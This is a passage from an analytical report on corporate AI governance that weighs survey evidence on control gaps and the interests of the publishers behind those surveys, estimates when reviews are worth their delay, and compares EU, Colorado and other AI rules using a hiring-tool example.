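Its results support that claim. A company can't test an AI system it doesn't know it has, and 59% of companies lack a finished inventory of theirs. More than a third of executives said pressure to adopt AI quickly was holding governance back. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, reports on a survey of 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year. Only 40% of those organisations changed their AI governance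 policy or framework in response, though some of the incidents may not have called for a change.

There is also a good case that "lag" is too harsh. Companies are already working on most of the controls they lack. If every company finished the work it had in progress, 84% would have an inventory and 77% would have structured challenge. Large companies also already have procedures for approving software, protecting data and auditing decisions, so AI is under some control even where it has no special one. In the Institute's survey, 87% of executives expected their existing risk structures to be adequate. A company that uses AI only to draft emails may need little more.

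That 87% is less conclusive than it seems because it combines the 48% who think most of their current structure will be enough with some changes and the 39% who expect it to work well but are still assessing it. Executives may also be poor judges of which controls they need. When EY (2025) asked senior executives to pick the right controls for five AI risks, only 12% answered correctly on average. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%.

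"In progress" can also mean anything from a first draft to a final check. A year earlier, across all the measures in that EY survey of 975 executives, fewer than 2% had no plans to implement them (Insurance Journal, 2025). Because almost every company had plans, having them is little help in predicting which companies will finish.

The best available evidence of a growing gap is the rise in the share of organisations that couldn't tell whether employees were using unapproved AI tools, from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026, according to Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026). AvePoint, which sells software for managing and protecting company data, commissioned the research. The increase could mean that AI is spreading faster than companies can track it, or that managers have become more honest about what they can't see. Either explanation would make earlier answers less reliable.

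On this evidence, many companies use AI before their controls are ready, but it is less clear that the gap between use and controls is widening. The Institute could help settle this by repeating its survey. If the work in progress in April 2026 was real, the share of companies with a full inventory should soon be much closer to 84% than to 41%.

### What other surveys found, and what their publishers sell

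Four other surveys from 2026 give a worse picture of AI controls than Morgan Stanley's. The accounting firm EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives and concluded that autonomous AI was outpacing oversight. IBM's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) covers technology chiefs, mostly at very large organisations. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* reports results from a OneTrust survey, and its *HFS Survey Finds 96% of Respondents Report Significant AI Governance Gaps* covers a study by HFS Research and the cloud company Rackspace.

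| Survey | Who answered | Headline result | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, September | 202 AI decision-makers at US public companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | 98% have a formal AI policy, but 47% have bypassed their governance process | Audits, consulting and technology risk services |
| IBM, January to April | 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 geographies | 77% say AI adoption is outpacing governance | AI software and consulting |
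| OneTrust, June and July | 1,200 business decision-makers at companies with revenue of at least $100 million | 96% had at least one AI project slowed or complicated by governance | Software for AI governance |
| HFS with Rackspace, August and September | 502 AI decision-makers at companies with revenue of at least $100 million | 96% have significant gaps in AI governance | Rackspace runs AI systems for other companies |

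Each headline suggests a need for something the publisher sells. A company worried by EY's findings might pay for an independent review, and one worried by OneTrust's might buy software that speeds reviews up. OneTrust's *Organizations Are Spending Almost 40% More Time on AI Risk YoY* (2025) calls the company "the AI-ready governance platform". HFS recommends assigning someone to run AI systems after launch, and lists managed-services firms such as Rackspace among the options. These interests affect which questions a publisher asks and which results it puts first, though they don't make the answers false.

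The two 96% figures also depend on low thresholds. A company counts toward OneTrust's total if governance slowed or complicated even one of its AI projects. If a company has 50 projects and each has a 6% chance of being affected, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be. The 96% figure could therefore be accurate even if governance affected only a small share of projects.

EY's results are the most useful of the four because they separate written rules from what companies do. Neely (2026), an adviser who summarised the findings in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, adds that 26% of respondents couldn't detect unauthorised AI agents in their systems, and 36% had had an AI incident that caused material harm. EY's 98% for policies is more than double Morgan Stanley's figure for any control, which makes sense because keeping an inventory or running tests takes continuing work, unlike writing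 a policy.

The 47% who had bypassed their process is probably the most telling figure. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes this group as decision-makers who know their organisation did this to deploy AI faster. Any cases they didn't know about would push the share higher. But a company that bypassed its process once, for an urgent security fix, counts the same as one that ignores it every week.

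IBM's respondents reported an average of 54 incidents with AI agents per organisation in a year. IBM classes about nine of these (17%) as severe, meaning they took more than four hours to contain. Organisations expect to run an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than today. This implies that they run about 1,200 now, or roughly 22 agents for each yearly incident. These are averages, so a few organisations with thousands of agents could account for many of the incidents.

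The surveys' incident totals differ mainly because they count different things. In a later EY survey, 99% of organisations had at least one agent problem or near miss that needed attention, but EY did not assess how serious the problems were. The 36% with material harm is a better measure of damage, and IBM's figure of nine severe incidents is a better measure of disruption.

OneTrust's respondents were the most positive about agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved*, reports that 47% of organisations encourage staff to use agents with controls already in place, while 40% encourage it as they develop the controls. Only 17% rate their governance at the highest level. These figures are closer to Morgan Stanley's finding that controls are only partly in place than the more alarming headlines are.

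### When a review is worth the delay

Controls can reduce the gains from AI by delaying useful tools, or increase them by stopping harmful ones. OneTrust's figures show that delays are common. In EY's September survey, 92% of the companies that put AI through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about whether or how to use it.

A rough rule for any single review is:

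value of a review ≈ (chance of a serious fault × chance the review catches it × cost of the fault) − cost of the delay

The table applies the rule to the retail chain's hiring tool and to a tool that summarises meetings. All the inputs are invented.

| | Hiring tool | Meeting summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault | 20% | 5% |
| Chance the review catches it | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of the fault | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
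| Expected saving from the review | $200,000 | $500 |
| Benefit lost in a one-month delay | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Value of a one-month review** | **+$150,000** | **−$49,500** |

A month of checking is well worth it for only one of the two tools. The length of the review also matters, because a four-month review of the hiring tool would cost as much as the tool saved. A company that puts every AI project through the same slow review will lose money on most of them, but skipping reviews altogether will save time only until an expensive failure.

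Risk tiers are meant to solve this problem, yet they are among the less common controls in Morgan Stanley's survey. EY uses a version of them. According to CIO Dive, EY has a fast track for ideas that have a clear business case and meet its security, ethics and compliance rules, with quarterly checks afterwards. Riskier ideas go through two slower tracks with closer monitoring.

Slow reviews can also lead employees to use unapproved AI. A third of OneTrust's respondents had seen this happen because approved tools or processes weren't available quickly enough. The company then takes on the risk the review was meant to prevent, and it loses some of the productivity gain because staff who hide how they use AI can't share it with colleagues.

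The 92% figure doesn't show that reviews save more than they cost. A company that ran many reviews counts toward the 92% even if only one of them found a problem, and that problem could be minor. EY would have to report how many projects each company reviewed, what the problems would have cost, and how long the reviews took for readers to judge the reviews' value.

### Do better-governed companies gain more?

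The newest study linking controls with returns is a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY and the research firm Oxford Economics. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reports that EY looked for organisations that could monitor most or all of their AI agents, detect problems and recover from them. Only 6% of respondents, or about 105, could do all three.

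| | Organisations with full controls | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Named time or cost savings on tasks as a leading benefit | 64% | 39% |
| Stopped every incorrect agent action before it took effect | 77% | 62% |
| Willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval | 54% | 33% |

The second row covers only organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action. The share of organisations that named savings as a leading benefit differs by 25 points, which is too large to be chance, but it doesn't measure how much they saved.

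The last row suggests one way controls could raise productivity. A company that can spot and reverse a bad payment within minutes can let an agent make payments without waiting for a person to approve each one. Controls would then save more time than they take. But high earnings from agents could also lead to better controls, since companies that already earn a lot from them may be able to afford better monitoring. Full coverage is also easier for an organisation with five agents than for one with 5,000.

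IBM found that organisations with controls built into their systems had operating margins 18% higher than those that relied on manual governance, and ran 16 times as many agents. IBM warns that such results are associations and don't prove causation, and it doesn't mention any adjustment for industry in its published method.

Industry alone could produce a difference of that size. Suppose financial and technology companies have profit margins of 20% and consumer companies have margins of 5%, whatever their controls. If the two groups are equal in number and, as in Morgan Stanley's figures, 59% of the first and 25% of the second have a full inventory, financial and technology companies make up 70% of the companies with one but only 35% of those without. Companies with a full inventory then have an average margin of 15.5%, about 50% higher than the 10.3% average for the rest, even though the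 inventory had no effect on profit.

The other studies have similar problems. HFS found that 37% of companies using AI in one function said their main AI programme had met its business case, compared with 28% of those using it in several functions and 56% of those where it was part of standard operations. The dip in the middle fits the idea that spreading AI across a company is harder than starting with it, but each stage covers different companies, and those whose programmes failed may never have reached the last one. Grant Thornton's *The AI proof gap* (2026) reports that 58% of organisations with fully integrated AI had revenue growth from it, compared with 15% of those still running pilots. This comparison has the same weakness, because companies tend to expand projects that are already working.

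GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* reports that companies with stronger results scale gradually and build governance alongside their AI. This seems sensible and agrees with the other surveys, but the agreement adds little evidence because every study could have the same bias towards well-run companies.

A company could get a much better answer by randomly assigning its own medium-risk AI projects to a two-week or an eight-week review, then comparing savings, faults and repair costs a year later. The experiment would cost little because the company has to review the projects anyway.

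Well-designed controls probably help with high-stakes uses, while slow reviews of harmless tools probably reduce productivity. Existing surveys can't show which effect is larger across a whole company.

### Why board skills can't explain productivity

The Institute's comparison of board skills with productivity gains can't settle the question either. The Institute used it to suggest that consumer staples boards may need more AI expertise.

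The board data cover only large American companies, while AlphaWise interviewed executives in five countries, including some at very small firms. The categories in the two sets of data also don't match, because the consumer staples sector includes makers of food, drinks and soap as well as the shops that sell them.

Real estate has the highest share of boards with at least one director who has AI skills, yet its executives probably reported the smallest gains in AlphaWise's first wave. Health care has a below-average share, and its executives probably reported the largest gains. Taken at face value, this comparison would support the strange conclusion that companies should remove AI experts from their boards.

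The productivity differences are also small enough to be largely due to chance, and a director's past experience affects how fast staff work only indirectly, if at all. Directors don't choose the software a shop uses to schedule deliveries. They can ask whether anyone tested it, who is responsible for it and what happens when it fails, but ISS doesn't record whether they ask.

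## Which rules apply to companies that use AI

Of the 200 executives Morgan Stanley surveyed in April 2026, 38% called regulatory complexity their main barrier to better AI governance, more than twice the share for any other answer. In North America it was 43%. Yet as of December 2026, the new AI laws place few duties on an ordinary company that uses AI, and it mostly has to follow older rules on privacy, discrimination and financial services. Colorado's AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's main requirements for high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027.

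### Complicated rules and unsettled rules

Rules can be hard to follow because there are many of them, or because nobody knows what they will be. A retailer with shops in ten states might face ten different hiring laws, but a lawyer can explain each one and estimate the cost of complying. If one of those states keeps rewriting its law, the lawyer can only guess what complying with it will cost.

The survey doesn't separate these two problems. "Regulatory complexity" was the only listed barrier about regulation, so an executive worried about unsettled rules probably chose it too. Looking two to three years ahead, 30% expected regulatory compliance to be their largest AI risk. The Institute's summary adds the 5% who chose legal risks around intellectual property, and describes the combined 35% as a focus on "uncertainty about complying with regulation". But an executive who expected clear,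 expensive rules would also have chosen regulatory compliance.

Compliance was the top future risk for 37% of executives at European companies, compared with 25% in North America and 26% in Asia-Pacific. A higher figure for Europe is plausible because Europe has the broadest AI law. But for the three figures to average 30%, roughly 80 of the 200 respondents must have been in Europe, and with groups that small, a gap of 11 or 12 points could be due to chance. Many of the companies also operate in several regions, so an American executive may have been worrying about European law.

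In April 2026, Colorado's first AI law was due to start on 30 June and the EU's high-risk rules on 2 August. Lawmakers were trying to change both and have since succeeded, so executives might answer differently now.

### Developers and deployers

AI laws usually divide duties between the company that builds a system (the developer, or "provider" in EU law) and the company that uses it (the deployer). EU law defines a deployer as anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A supermarket chain that buys a hiring tool is a deployer, and the software company that made the tool is the developer.

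A chain that builds its own hiring tool is both provider and deployer in Germany, because EU law treats a company that puts a system into service under its own name as the provider. In Colorado the same chain would be only a deployer, as long as it didn't let other companies use the tool.

Some of the best-known American AI laws hardly affect companies that only use AI. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 target large companies that build the most advanced models. New York requires such developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue that buys a chatbot from one of them has no such duties. These laws therefore account for little of the burden that most executives in the survey described.

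### What the EU requires, and when

The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to how it is used. Its heaviest duties for companies that use AI apply to high-risk uses, which include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. Forecasting demand for strawberries and drafting product descriptions are not among them.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), citing late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, with examples of what each means for a deployer.

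| From | What a deployer has to do |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Avoid banned uses, such as inferring employees' emotions in most circumstances, and help staff understand AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Follow transparency rules, such as labelling deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Avoid using AI to make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Meet the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit checks |
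| 2 August 2028 | Meet the high-risk duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

The July amendment also softened the training duty. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, companies must now support staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough about it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* will require deployers of high-risk AI systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and put trained people with real authority in charge of oversight. If deployers control the input data, they must make sure it suits the system's purpose. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and stop using it and alert the provider and authorities if they find a serious risk. They must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them, and tell employees and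 their representatives before using it at work. The Austrian regulator RTR adds that people seriously affected by a decision will be able to demand an explanation of the AI's role in it.

Many systems already on sale may never have to meet these requirements. The amended Act exempts operators, including deployers, if the system was on the market before the high-risk rules start and its design doesn't change significantly afterwards. The exemption depends on when the provider first sold that type and model, so a retailer could buy a hiring tool in 2029 and still be exempt if an identical version was on sale in 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they were on sale before the rules start.

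This gives software companies a reason to launch products before December 2027 and then change them as little as possible. It also creates uncertainty about which updates count as significant design changes, because AI products change often. Fixing a bug probably doesn't count, while replacing the underlying model probably does. Regulators and courts will have to decide the cases in between.

### What Colorado requires from January

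Colorado passed one of the first broad state AI laws in 2024 but never enforced it. Lawmakers delayed its start from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and the AI company xAI sued to stop it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Less than three weeks later, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement.

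Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI and to assess its impact every year. The new law drops both duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law mainly gives people the right to know about automated decisions and to challenge them.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to tools that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, home sales and rentals, loans, insurance, health care, education or essential public services. A tool that ranks job applicants counts if recruiters use the ranking. One that only summarises applications for a recruiter doesn't. From 1 January 2027, a deployer has to:

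- tell people beforehand that it uses such a tool
- explain the decision and the tool's role within 30 days if the outcome is unfavourable
- let people correct wrong information about them, and offer human review where that is "commercially reasonable"
- keep records for at least three years

The human reviewer must have the power to change the decision, and must look at the original evidence rather than simply accept the tool's output. This would rule out the common shortcut of clicking "approve" on a list of scores.

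Developers must tell deployers what their tool is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, where it is known to fail and how to review its results. They must also announce important updates. These rules could help companies in Colorado whose suppliers aren't open enough about risk.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. Until 2030, though, the attorney general will normally give companies 60 days to fix a problem first, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time. Companies that make an honest effort to comply probably face little risk at first.

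### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, and Colorado has been one of its main targets, according to the privacy group EPIC. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC argues federal agencies can't either, and that it has fought every such attempt since the order.

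Congress could override state AI laws, but it hasn't done so. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed blocking such laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The block would cover state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would most clearly affect laws like California's SB 53. It might also remove Colorado's duties for employers, depending on how broadly Congress defined development.

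The November midterm elections probably won't settle soon which rules companies must follow. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, argues that the elections won't end the mix of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. Waiting for a federal standard before preparing for Colorado's law is risky, because the state law takes effect within weeks.

### Older laws that already apply

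Since 2018, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has barred companies from using software alone to make decisions that seriously affect people, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A company therefore can't avoid the rule just by describing its software's output as advice.

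Privacy law can also make it harder to check for discrimination. Testing whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The July amendment lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

Discrimination laws apply whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Under Colorado's new law, using an automated tool is no defence, and a court can divide liability between the tool's developer and the company using it according to fault. A contract generally can't make one of them pay the other's share, so a supplier's promise to cover all discrimination claims against a retailer may be unenforceable.

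Financial companies have more rules to follow, but they can meet some of them through existing compliance work. Under the AI Act, banks can meet the duty to monitor high-risk systems by following the governance rules that already apply to them. Colorado lets lenders use the notices that federal credit law requires, provided these contain the information the state requires. The latest American guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, according to Monitaur, which sells software to fill that gap.

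Britain, Japan and Australia, where AlphaWise also interviewed executives, have placed fewer new duties on companies that use AI. British companies must follow data protection and equality law, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some limits on automated decisions while keeping the right to human intervention. Under Japan's 2025 AI law, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the law sets no fines. Australia's government decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws, but from 10 December 2026 organisations covered by the country's Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies how they use personal information in important automated decisions.

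### A hiring tool in Germany and Colorado

Suppose the retail chain from the earlier example uses its hiring tool for shops in Germany and Colorado. In each place, 1,000 people apply every year, and recruiters read only the 200 highest-scoring applications.

| | Germany | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Already required | Assess the privacy risks, tell applicants about automated decisions, avoid fully automated rejections unless an exception applies, and don't discriminate | Don't discriminate |
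| Before scoring applicants | From 2 December 2027, tell applicants and any affected staff about the tool | From 1 January 2027, tell applicants about the tool |
| While using the tool | From 2 December 2027, assign a trained overseer, monitor the tool and keep logs for at least six months | From 1 January 2027, keep records for at least three years |
| After a rejection | From 2 December 2027, explain the tool's role if an applicant asks | From 1 January 2027, explain it within 30 days, and offer corrections and human review on request |

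The December 2027 duties apply only if the tool isn't exempt as an older model. Whether or not it is exempt, the chain already has a problem in Germany because nobody reads 800 of the 1,000 applications. The tool in effect rejects those people on its own, which the GDPR generally forbids. Recruiters could look at every application, but that would use up much of the time the tool saves.

A company may also need its employees' agreement. In Germany, works councils elected by employees have to approve a company's guidelines for selecting staff, even if AI helps draw them up. The AI Act doesn't override such protections, because it lets countries keep laws that are more favourable to workers (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

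In Colorado the chain can keep its process but has to send at least 800 explanations a year. If 5% of recipients ask for a human review and each review takes half an hour, the reviews would take 20 hours a year. If the chain sent no explanations and each missing one counted as a violation, the maximum fine would be $16 million, although the chain would normally get a chance to fix the problem first.

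The law firm Proskauer advises employers to start by finding out which of their tools the Colorado law may cover. Many can't do that easily because they haven't finished an inventory of their AI models.

The chain can't apply the stricter rule everywhere. Colorado requires it to keep records for three years, while German employers usually delete rejected applicants' files after about six months because the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The chain will need two filing systems, but it can plan for this added complexity.

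Other questions are still open:

- In Colorado, the attorney general has to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what the explanations must contain and how human review works. Companies may have little time to adjust to them.
- xAI's lawsuit could delay the Colorado law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May.
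- In Europe, the standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards, which the European Commission calls "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty". The Commission also has to publish guidelines on deployers' duties.

### Whether unclear rules delay investment

A company that can't recover what it spends on an AI tool has good reason to wait until it knows the rules. Suppose a tool would bring in $40,000 a year for five years, with an even chance that strict rules will start after one year and cost $30,000 a year to follow. The company could build the tool for $150,000 or rent one for $30,000 a year and cancel at any time.

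| Expected profit | Start now | Wait a year for the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Build the tool | −$10,000 | +$5,000 |
| Rent the tool | +$30,000 | +$20,000 |

If the company builds now, it makes $50,000 under light rules and loses $70,000 under strict ones, for an average loss of $10,000. If it waits, it gives up a year of benefits but avoids building a tool that would lose money. If it rents instead, starting now is better than waiting, because it can collect the first year's profit and cancel if the rules turn out to be strict.

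Uncertainty should therefore delay large custom systems much more than subscriptions. American finance chiefs told Baslandze and colleagues that subscriptions, services and training made up more than half of AI spending, which makes much of it look easy to reverse. But companies can't recover the money they spend on training and integration, so real subscriptions are less flexible than the one in the example.

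There is also plenty of evidence that companies go ahead with AI without waiting. British firms' use of AI kept rising during 2025, and many organisations in EY's survey had bypassed even their own governance process.

But rising adoption doesn't prove that unclear rules do no harm, since it might have risen faster with clear ones. Morgan Stanley's figures can't show whether unclear rules slowed adoption, because the Institute asked what was holding back governance, not investment. An executive could find the rules confusing and still buy AI software.

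The new laws barely touch the areas where companies report the most improvement, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they will have a large effect. Software development, customer service and marketing topped AlphaWise's list for the United States, while human resources, where the rules are strictest, came near the bottom. Colorado's law specifically excludes marketing and the routine sorting of customer requests, and the EU's high-risk list mostly covers other uses. Regulation could still slow down lenders and insurers, whose main business is making decisions that these laws cover.

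Many in the technology industry warned that Colorado's 2024 law would drive companies out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so nobody could find out whether they were right.

Researchers could now run a better test, because the EU's postponement changed the timetable for hiring tools but not for marketing tools. If the approaching rules had been holding companies back, growth in purchases of hiring tools after July 2026 should have exceeded growth in purchases of marketing tools by more in the EU than in Britain. This comparison would measure the combined effect of the rules' strictness and their lack of clarity. To separate the two, researchers could look at how purchases change when the missing standards and guidelines come out, which will make the rules clearer but no less strict.
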